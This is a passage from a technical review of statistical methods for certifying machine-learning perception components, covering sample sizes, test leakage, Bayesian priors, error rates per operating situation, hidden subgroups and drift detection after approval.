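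Pai chose $\delta$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety limit, but the two numbers have different purposes. As GS and colleagues explain, the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample, while the limit on the failure rate sets how much risk is acceptable. An authority could combine a strict limit with 95 per cent confidence, or a lenient limit with 99.9 per cent.

### The TÜV Austria method

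These formulas assume that developers draw their tests at random from actual use. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz have built a certification method around that assumption. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced an audit catalogue for low-risk models trained on examples with known answers. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) then set out the method's main statistical elements: a defined distribution of inputs, minimum performance requirements and a test on independent random samples.

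Nobody can write the distribution of camera images as a formula, so the developers describe in words how to draw a random case. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe how the inputs arise, specify technical conditions such as camera resolution, and give a sampling procedure that an outsider could repeat. The procedure has to fix the mix of cases because a detector's miss rate changes when the test suite contains more fog.

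Two people may interpret the same description differently. Schweighofer and colleagues propose using the interpretation of an average informed user, similar to the average consumer in product liability law. This is a sensible way to settle disputes, but it is hardly precise enough for an error limit of 2 in 10,000, where a small disagreement about which foggy mornings fit the description could change the result.

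The minimum performance requirements come from a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues observe that in ordinary engineering, this analysis takes the likelihood of a failure as given. For a learned component, developers instead decide what likelihood would be acceptable and make it a target for the model, much as the runway-sign detector's target came from a fault tree.

The test assumes that the model is not good enough until the developers have strong evidence that it is. Suppose the error rate must be no higher than 10 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues show that 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough at 95 per cent confidence, because the error rate could still be as high as 11.5 per cent. With 188 out of 200, the accuracy is the same but the upper bound on the error rate falls to 9.6 per cent, so the model passes.

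Nessler and colleagues want developers to draw the test cases after training. They oppose fixed test sets for certification because information about the cases would eventually reach the people who train the models. They also criticised the draft EU AI Act for demanding "sufficiently representative" test data without requiring random samples from a defined distribution. Schweighofer and colleagues say that the Act, adopted in 2024, still lacks an exact definition of representativeness for complex data such as images.

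The method suits a model that stays fixed after testing. It does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Nessler and colleagues accept that the method often requires a very large number of samples and consider this unavoidable in many applications.

### What spoils a test

Test data can be unrepresentative even if every image is realistic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while another who chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. If the supplier promised 90 per cent, the testers would disagree about whether the program meets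 the promise, and testing more images in the same proportions would not settle the disagreement.

Reusing a test set gives bad models more chances to pass. If developers test 20 versions whose error rates are exactly at the limit, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The real probability may be lower because versions tested on the same set don't give fully independent results, or higher because developers learn from each failed attempt which cases to improve.

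Information can leak into training without anyone looking at the results. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers divided 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data. The model could recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same dataset, its performance was worse.

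Label errors matter more as the required failure rate falls. If annotators mark a nonexistent sign in 1 of every 1,000 images, 15,000 tests will produce about 15 false failures. Developers can review these, but they may never notice a sign that both the annotator and the detector have missed. If a detector misses 4 signs in 10,000 and annotators overlook half of those signs, perhaps because of fog, the measured miss rate will be about 2 in 10,000, so the detector will appear to meet the limit.

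Correlated samples make a test look larger than it is. Fifteen thousand images may come from only 1,250 approaches with twelve images each. If the images in an approach all succeed or fail together, the developers have only 1,250 independent tests. Even if none of these fails, they can show only that the miss rate is below about 24 in 10,000, which is twelve times the limit.

### Counting frames or counting drives

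*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) measured how much this matters for a lidar car detector. The detector consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The system rejects a detection if a measure of uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Of the two measures, one rises when the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and the other rises when they are less confident that a car is there.

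Patel and Jung chose each threshold to limit the average share of a frame's accepted detections that are wrong. They then applied it unchanged in another condition, for example using a threshold chosen for near cars on far ones, or one chosen for clear weather in rain. They also transferred thresholds between nuScenes and KITTI, another collection of recorded drives, with a separately trained detector for each. They used a statistical test to determine whether the limit held in the new condition, did not hold, or could not be settled from the data.

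Only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer when each continuous recording counted as one test, compared with 168 when every frame counted as an independent test. For an error-rate limit of 1 in 100, each condition required at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it at a stricter error probability. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, only 24 of which show rain in daylight.

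The frame-based results still describe what happened in these recordings, although their stated confidence is not valid. Thresholds chosen for a limit of 1 in 10 often failed when Patel and Jung applied them to distant cars or to rain. At a limit of 1 in 100, the threshold based on disagreement failed in every random division of the data when they transferred it from nuScenes to KITTI. The thresholds that met this limit after a transfer accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Because a system can meet a limit on wrong detections by rejecting nearly everything, a limit on missed objects is also needed.

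Some of the failures did not show up in AUROC, a common summary score that measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Change of condition | Share of all detections that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.729 to 0.655 |
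| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% to 55% | 0.749 to 0.905 |

The AUROC rose slightly in rain, but the average share of wrong detections that the system accepted also rose, from 9 to 17 per cent. Rain may not be the cause, since the rainy recordings also come from different places and show different traffic. The nuScenes networks had only about half their usual training, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform. The shortage of independent recordings would affect any detector tested on these data.

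### Using earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about the failure rate before testing, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They express it as a prior distribution over possible failure rates and update it with the test results. If the prior is equivalent to 10,000 failure-free approaches, they need only about 5,000 more to reach 15,000. But this assumes that the earlier approaches tested the same model under the same operational profile.

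A more cautious method requires only a partial prior. Suppose experts are 90 per cent sure that the system misses no more than 1 sign in 10,000. The least favourable prior that fits this statement puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above the limit of 2 in 10,000. After $n$ failure-free tests, the probability that the system meets the limit is then about

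$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.0001n}}{0.9\,e^{-0.0001n} + 0.1\,e^{-0.0002n}}.$$

The Bayesian probability that the system is good enough reaches 95 per cent after about 7,500 tests, half the number the zero-failure rule requires. If the experts start out only 50 per cent sure, it takes about 29,400 tests, nearly twice as many as the rule requires. The comparison is not exact, because the zero-failure rule does not give a probability that this particular system is good enough. It still shows that the saving comes from the experts' confidence, which they have to justify.

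Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the necessary prior knowledge is hard to obtain for learned components, because small changes can alter a model's output and images have a vast number of possible values.

### Weighting small regions by use

Dong and colleagues instead divide the possible inputs into small cells. They weight the model's error rate in each cell by the probability that the next input falls there, just as the overall miss rate combines the rates for fog at dawn and other situations.

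They demonstrate the method on a model that sorts points in a square into two classes. They use the distances between points with different labels to choose cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same correct label, which gives 62,500 cells. They estimate the operational profile by smoothing the density of the collected points. They then sample points within each cell to measure the model's error rate there, and add up these rates, weighted by the operational profile. Because one label covers a whole cell, they can test the model on far more points than anyone has labelled.

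The method relies on seven assumptions, including that the collected data follow the operational profile and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The most doubtful one is that the model's most frequent answer is correct in cells without labelled data, which Dong and colleagues use to estimate the error there. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the calculation counts no errors.

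This may help to explain why the estimated error rate in the demonstration is only 0.49 per cent, when the model got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong. The published upper bound, 0.4899 per cent, also looks too low. It adds 1.96 times the listed variance to the estimate, but the formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.9 per cent. Either the bound is wrong or the table lists standard deviations as variances.

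For photographs, there are far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features, estimate the operational profile from those, and check a random sample of cells. They assume that sampling is the main source of uncertainty and neglect errors in the estimated profile and in the cells' error rates. The method is useful for organising evidence, but developers should not rely on it to show that the error rate is below a strict limit without also running an ordinary random test.

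### Simulating rare failures

To observe an event with a probability of one in a million, a tester needs a million random runs on average. Multilevel splitting reduces this number by breaking the event into more common steps. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, the tester could keep the tenth of the runs in which the car comes closest, start new variations from those, and repeat. Six rounds reach events with a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and take 6,000 runs if each round has 1,000. Dong and colleagues use the technique to measure very low error rates within a cell. It works well only if runs approach failure gradually rather than fail suddenly.

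Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. If the sun shines into the camera on 1 per cent of approaches, the tester can simulate it on 50 per cent and give each of those approaches a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The other approaches get a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the 1 per cent figure is correct and the simulation includes every condition that causes failures.

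For ordinary programs, Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with proof. Their example is a safety monitor whose input is below 50 in 99.43 per cent of cases. A proof tool shows that the program is always correct for these inputs, so they sample only the remaining 0.57 per cent, where each run is about 175 times as informative as a run on a random input. In their experiments on rare failures confined to particular regions, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. They have not applied it to neural networks, and it assumes that developers know the distribution of inputs.

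### Modelling how often conditions occur

Developers often know least about the distribution of inputs. Wiesbrock proposes to model it explicitly. The model begins with a structured description of the operational design domain, for example the tracks, signals, weather and people that an automatic train may encounter. Engineers add how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then fills in the joint probabilities, which would be unmanageable to enter by hand.

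Testers can use the model to draw representative test cases and to calculate how many they need for a given limit and confidence level. They can also reweight old results. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs could give the dogs more weight and arrive at 90.7 per cent without new images. But 43 per cent of the result would then depend on only 100 images, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from a random sample of 340. Reweighting also cannot account for conditions that are missing from the tests.

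Engineers need separate evidence for the frequencies in the model. They can use records to find out how often it snows on a railway line, but perhaps not how often a person in dark clothing crosses the track in snow. An error in that figure carries over directly into the estimated failure rate, and drawing more test cases from the model will not reveal it.

### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that the tests would take impossibly long. They also rejected running several independently written versions and multiplying their failure rates, because the versions may fail on the same inputs, and a test to rule this out would take as long as testing the whole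 system to the required rate.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that Bayesian statistics offers no easy escape. If engineers know nothing useful beforehand and a system has run for $t$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours is about

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that a fleet will complete $10^7$ hours without a failure, the engineers would first need $9 \times 10^7$ failure-free hours. Prior knowledge would reduce the hours needed only if it were nearly as strong as the conclusion they want to reach.

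The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so most replies are about how to avoid requiring such a low error rate from one component. The runway-sign detector can have an error rate as high as 2 in 10,000 because pilots also watch for signs. Showing that a failure rate is within the nuclear regulators' usual limit of $10^{-3}$ per demand takes only about 3,000 failure-free tests.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a stronger reply for systems with a simple backup. Suppose the main channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the probability that the backup is imperfect is also 1 in 10,000. The probability that both fail is then at most 1 in 100 million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which demand comes next. Engineers may be able to build a simple braking monitor that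 is very probably perfect. This is much harder for pedestrian detection, because a backup that recognises pedestrians would normally be a learned component too, and therefore imperfect.

Experience in service can support stricter claims over time. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in a year without a failure, those 3 million hours are evidence for a failure rate below one in a million per hour. The same fleet would need 1,000 years without a failure to support a rate below one in a billion, and the authority has to approve the aircraft before any of this evidence exists.

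Developers can simulate 3 billion hours much more quickly, but then they have to show that the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose it leaves out a kind of glare that occurs once in a million hours and always makes the system fail. The system could complete all 3 billion simulated hours without a failure and still fail a thousand times more often in real use than the limit allows.

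## Error rates for separate operating situations

A large random test can measure a detector's average miss rate precisely and still leave a dangerous situation almost untested. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. The detector found 65.3 per cent of the 24,650 people in the validation images, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

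Those 22 people hardly affect the average. If the detector had found all of them, its recall would have risen from 0.6532 to 0.6539.

### From counts to an estimate for each situation

CUBICS is a method for collecting evidence about a component, for example while it runs in shadow mode, processing real inputs without controlling the vehicle. Developers choose a few conditions, such as weather and time of day, and treat each combination as a situation. They assume that the failure rate within a situation is roughly constant. For each situation they count the people found, $h$, and the people missed, $m$, and calculate

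$$b = \frac{h}{h+m+2}, \qquad d = \frac{m}{h+m+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{h+m+2}.$$

Belief $b$ is the support for the claim that the detector finds a person, disbelief $d$ is the support against it, and uncertainty $u$ is the part the evidence leaves open. The three add up to 1. The 2 works like two imaginary observations, so $u$ is 1 when there are no data and shrinks as real observations accumulate. The estimated recall is $b + au$, where $a$ is a prior guess, here 0.5. For fog at dawn or dusk, this gives 5/24 + 0.5 × 2/24 = 0.25.

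| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

These Bayesian formulas give a 95 per cent probability that recall in fog at dawn or dusk is between about 0.10 and 0.44. All of this wide range is well below the pooled figure. The range is probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and several of them may be in the same photograph.

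The prior guess matters more when there are few data. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, but raises the estimate for clear days by only 0.0004. In the most extreme case, the data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The measured recall is 0, whereas CUBICS gives an estimate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which shows that developers need more data.

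If recall in an operating situation is low and uncertainty is also low, developers need to improve the model. If recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high, they should test more in that situation before allowing the component to operate there.

### Why the average stays the same while uncertainty grows

CUBICS also combines the situations into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. Herd and colleagues took these weights from the test data. If situation $s$ contains $n_s$ of the $N$ people, the separate results add up to the pooled result again:

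$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\cdot\frac{h_s}{n_s} = \frac{\sum_s h_s}{N}.$$

The imaginary observations make almost no difference, so the recombined recall is also 0.6532. Keeping the situations separate lets developers replace the weights. If a vehicle encountered half of its pedestrians on clear days, 40 per cent on rainy nights and 10 per cent in fog at dawn or dusk, its expected recall would be 0.58.

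Although the averages are equal, the uncertainty of the recombined estimate is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.00008. Herd and colleagues explain that pooling hides how little evidence there is for rare situations and how uncertain their frequencies are. The recombined uncertainty also grows with the number of situations. Each situation starts with its own two imaginary observations, so its uncertainty is about $2/n_s$. Weighted by $n_s/N$, this adds about $2/N$, the same as the entire pooled uncertainty. Twenty situations therefore produce roughly twenty times the pooled uncertainty, even if all of them have plenty of data.

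An uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, which would make the margin of error 4.6 times as wide, not 21 times. Even 4.6 times overstates the sampling error, because both averages are the same number calculated from the same images. Developers should treat the higher uncertainty as a warning that they may have little evidence for some situations, and look at the situations separately to find out which.

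### When the weather label is wrong

In service, the vehicle has to work out which situation it is in. If it is unsure, CUBICS splits each observation between the possible situations. For example, if the vehicle is 80 per cent sure that the weather is clear and 20 per cent sure that it is foggy, failing to detect a person adds 0.8 to the misses for clear weather and 0.2 to those for fog. Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations, and the estimates approached the true failure rates. But the simulation always supplied the correct situation, so it did not test the splitting.

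A separate test of wrong labels moved up to half of the clear-day results into another situation. For snowy nights, which already had a lot of data, the estimated recall rose moderately. For fog at dawn, even a few wrong labels had a visible effect. According to the formulas, moving 1 per cent of the clear-day results, about 42 people, raises the estimate for fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and reduces its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

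Herd and colleagues conclude that wrong labels mainly make situations look more alike and do not lead to overconfident estimates. This is too optimistic for rare situations, where a few wrong labels can make the detector look much better than it is and the evidence look stronger. Rare situations have few images, so people can check all of their labels by hand.

### The cost of separate claims

Suppose developers want to show that the miss rate is below 1 in 100 in each of 20 situations. By the zero-failure rule, which *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) also applies to fatal accidents per kilometre, showing this for one situation at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 tests without a miss. Across all 20 situations, however, the chance that at least one such claim is wrong can reach 64 per cent.

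To keep the chance of making at least one false claim below 5 per cent, developers can divide the 5 per cent equally among the 20 claims, allowing 0.25 per cent for each. The number of tests is proportional to the logarithm of this figure. Since 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, its logarithm is twice as large, and each situation needs about twice as many tests as a single pooled claim would. All 20 situations together need about 40 times as many.

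| Situations | Permitted error per claim | Failure-free tests per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 11,940 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 75,700 |

The doubling is necessary if developers keep the situations that pass and exclude the rest, because they then have up to 20 chances of keeping a bad one. If the authority approves the component only when all 20 situations pass, 299 tests per situation are enough. A wrong approval would then require a bad situation to pass its own test, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

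Developers can also divide the permitted error unequally, allowing more for claims that take more resources to test. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives an example with two claims, one about perception failures and one about how often obstacles appear. With permitted errors of 8 and 2 per cent, the example needs 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 kilometres of driving. *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (2024) describes how to reduce testing by accepting that a few of the claims may be wrong, which is hard to justify if one of the claims is about, for example, pedestrians in fog.

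Tests that allow no failures are especially likely to reject a good detector when there are many situations. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 in every situation is ten times better than required, but its chance of completing all 11,940 tests without a miss is about 1 in 150,000. Allowing some misses in each situation would require still more tests. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests in a single situation.

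Random sampling requires even more labelling for rare situations. If people appear in fog at dawn or dusk as rarely as in the BDD100K test, developers would have to label about 670,000 people to obtain 597 in that situation. Filming on foggy mornings and using the operational profile to weight the results takes much less work.

### Choosing the situations

Engineers can start from published lists of operating conditions, such as ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, both cited in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026). For perception, *The missing link* (2021) recommends splitting the claim about errors according to conditions that make errors more likely without changing how the vehicle should drive. These conditions include lighting, weather, and an object's colour and size.

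Deciding when to stop dividing situations is harder. Wiesbrock proposes continuing until the component is equally likely to fail on any case within a situation. For example, "fog at dawn" is still too broad if the detector mostly misses people in grey coats. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources.

The number of situations also grows very quickly. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that every combination of a few values, such as rain with darkness, appears in at least one test. There are 405 pairs of values in this example, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include them all. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset $D$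 as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ values that appear in the data and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. A dataset that contains 324 of the 405 pairs has a coverage of 80 per cent.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that testing combinations of two to four inputs reveals over 90 per cent of failures in conventional software. A learned component may need far more than one test per combination. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that such methods provide no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful.

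Combinations of feature values are still useful for finding hard cases. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features, including the digit and the density of the ink, and looked for pairs of values that were missing from the training data. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 per cent of the images whose pairs had all appeared in the training data and 18 per cent of those with at least one missing pair. The result depended on the choice of features. When they left out a feature that another network had learned from the images, the training data's coverage of pairs no longer correlated with errors.

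A test set built from combinations does not give the right average, however. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, whose developer stated an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that weighted all combinations equally gave clearly different results. Selecting images according to how often each attribute occurs brought the measured accuracy much closer to the stated figure, and modelling how the attributes depend on each other brought it closer still.

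### Finding groups that nobody listed

Some dangerous groups do not correspond to any condition on the list. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80 per cent of the cases in the test set had one. The model therefore performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk.

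A radiologist discovered this pattern by reviewing the model's errors. Experts can also define and label subgroups in advance. In a hip-fracture dataset, such labels showed that a model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1 per cent found only 90 per cent of subtle fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an algorithm that groups images by the model's internal features. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17 per cent of the high-error group showed drains, compared with 84 per cent of the low-error group. On another dataset, the algorithm barely separated the subgroups that experts had identified.

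Slice discovery develops this third approach. A program searches for a slice $G$, a group of similar inputs, on which the average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] > \tau.$$

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a program to search for groups on which a model that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays performs poorly. The program formed 15 groups based on general image features and the model's predictions, without using the correct diagnoses. It repeatedly found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60 per cent, compared with around 90 per cent on most groups. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal such weak groups.

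For skin lesions, the program found a group on which the model was only 5 per cent accurate. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. Because the program uses the model's predictions to form groups, it may simply have collected the model's false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues found the right groups when they added artificial marks to X-rays, but in real data nobody knows the true groups.

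The choice of features also determines which groups a program can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, October 2026) grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. Performance varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same sizes. Such differences can come from the imaging equipment and may not appear in patient records or a model's internal features. The number of groups also matters. To compare several methods, *CB-SLICE* (2026) tried between 2 and 20 groups and chose the number that separated the images best, which may not be the number that best isolates the errors.

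*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose possible weaknesses in object detectors, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the program keeps the proposal if errors become more common as the score rises. The program proposed 102 groups, and 74 per cent of them matched one of 21 kinds of detection error that three researchers had identified for comparison. It found 90 per cent of those 21 kinds.

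This is a strong result, but the benchmark is easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues replaced all the errors outside the researchers' list with correct answers, so the test could not show whether the program finds weaknesses that experts had overlooked. They also acknowledge that the program may miss weaknesses, especially those with few examples in the data.

Searching through many groups also produces false discoveries. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of people everywhere, and a program examines 100 groups of 50 people. There is a 92 per cent chance that at least one group will have a miss rate of 20 per cent or more by luck. Developers therefore need to define the group on one set of images and measure its error rate on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did. If the error rate is high on the second set too, they can add the group to the list of situations and work out what its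 members have in common.

### Limiting the average or the worst situation

With an error rate $r_s$ for each situation, an authority can limit the exposure-weighted average or the worst rate:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,r_s \le \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_s r_s \le \tau.$$

An average error rate weighted by how often each situation occurs is closer to the total harm than the error rate in the worst situation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a crash by its severity and by how often the scenario occurs, then adding up the results for all scenarios. A limit on the worst situation's error rate can direct effort away from the changes that prevent the most errors. Suppose clear weather accounts for 90 per cent of pedestrian images and fog at dawn for 1 per cent. Reducing the miss rate in clear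 weather from 1 to 0.5 per cent prevents 4.5 times as many misses as reducing it in fog from 20 to 10 per cent, but only the improvement in fog lowers the worst rate.

Unlike a limit on the average error rate, a limit on the error rate in the worst situation does not depend on the operational profile. If the miss rate is below 2 per cent in every situation, the average is below 2 per cent for any mixture of them, even when fog becomes more common.

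A system can also meet an error limit on average while treating some people unfairly. Wiesbrock describes a system that must miss no more than 1 in 100 million people on railway tracks. If it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin, and both groups are equally common, it roughly meets the limit on average but exposes people with dark skin to 200 times the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise argues that automated cars need to be more than just safer than human drivers overall, partly because they may transfer risk from some people to others.

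The worst error rate in any situation depends on how finely people divide the domain. Splitting a situation never lowers the true worst rate and often raises it. If every image were its own situation, a single miss would make the worst rate 100 per cent. A requirement on the worst rate therefore needs an agreed list of situations and enough data for each.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes both global and scenario-based criteria for automated vehicles, which is the most sensible solution. An authority could limit the average miss rate to 2 per cent and the rate in each listed situation to 5 per cent, with stricter limits where a miss is more likely to kill someone. The detector with a 20 per cent miss rate in fog at dawn would meet the limit on the average, at 1.19 per cent, but exceed the limit for that situation.

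The detector's developers could then improve the model or exclude fog at dawn from the operational design domain. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) similarly suggests operating an off-road vehicle only in the morning and afternoon, because none of its evening or night tests met all the requirements. A clock can enforce that restriction, but a vehicle must recognise fog to avoid it. If fog at dawn makes up 1 per cent of operation and the vehicle fails to recognise it one time in ten, 0.1 per cent of operation still takes place in fog at dawn, where the developers have not shown that the detector is safe.

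## Detecting drift after approval

After approval, a city may get more fog, a hospital may buy new scanners, or an authority may change its definition of what the component must detect. The error rates measured beforehand may then no longer apply. How soon anyone notices depends mostly on how quickly people can correctly label new cases.

### Three kinds of change

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that input $x$ occurs with correct output $y$. It can be split into two factors in two ways:

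$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Each kind of drift changes one of these factors and leaves its partner alone.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(x)$ | The correct answer for each input | A hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images |
| How common each outcome is, $P(y)$ | What each outcome looks like | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter |
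| The correct answer for the same input, $P(y \mid x)$ | The inputs | A new guideline lowers the size at which a lung nodule needs follow-up |

A model's error rate can rise when an outcome becomes more or less common, even if the model recognises it as well as before. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy patients. If 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, its error rate is 1.45 per cent. If 20 per cent have it, the error rate is 2.8 per cent.

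Real changes rarely fit one row of the table. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that an epidemic makes a disease more common, while mutations and vaccines may change its symptoms. They argue that monitoring should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, whichever factor is responsible.

### Why element-wise checks keep passing

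During the COVID-19 pandemic, the inputs to a chest X-ray model changed greatly with little effect on its average performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that looks for 14 findings. When the first wave arrived, a statistical comparison of images and model outputs detected the change after a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly moved. The change may still have harmed some patients, because an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them.

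The nodule guideline shows the opposite case. Suppose a model flags nodules of 8 millimetres or more, and a new guideline requires follow-up from 6 millimetres. The scans and the model's outputs don't change, but the model now misses every nodule between 6 and 8 millimetres.

Element-wise checks can pass throughout both changes. A unit test runs a fixed model on a stored image and compares the output with a stored answer, so its result stays the same until someone edits the test. Images still have the right size and probabilities still lie between 0 and 1, so contracts that check these properties pass. An assertion that compares successive scans of a patient also passes if the model misses the same small nodule each time. A contract that requires inputs to resemble the training data might flag the COVID-19 images, but scans that have not changed should still pass.

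### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single feature, such as the brightness of an image, developers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every brightness $z$, they calculate the share of reference images that are no brighter than $z$, written $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$, and the same share for recent images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

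$$D = \max_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|.$$

If half of the reference images but 80 per cent of the recent ones have a brightness of 100 or less, $D$ is at least 0.3. With 200 images in each set, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.14 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

Testing every pixel this way would be impractical, so developers first reduce each image to a few numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of doing this in *Failing Loudly*, using small photographs and handwritten digits with changes such as added noise and missing classes. Testing the output probabilities of an already trained classifier worked best overall. They also trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier does better than chance on images it has not seen, the inputs have changed. People can then label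 the images it most confidently identifies as new to find out whether the original model still handles them.

More data makes these tests more sensitive. In the hospital study, Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients. Their test never came close to raising an alarm with 500 images in each set, but it detected a 40 per cent increase with 4,000. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, which a large one takes in days.

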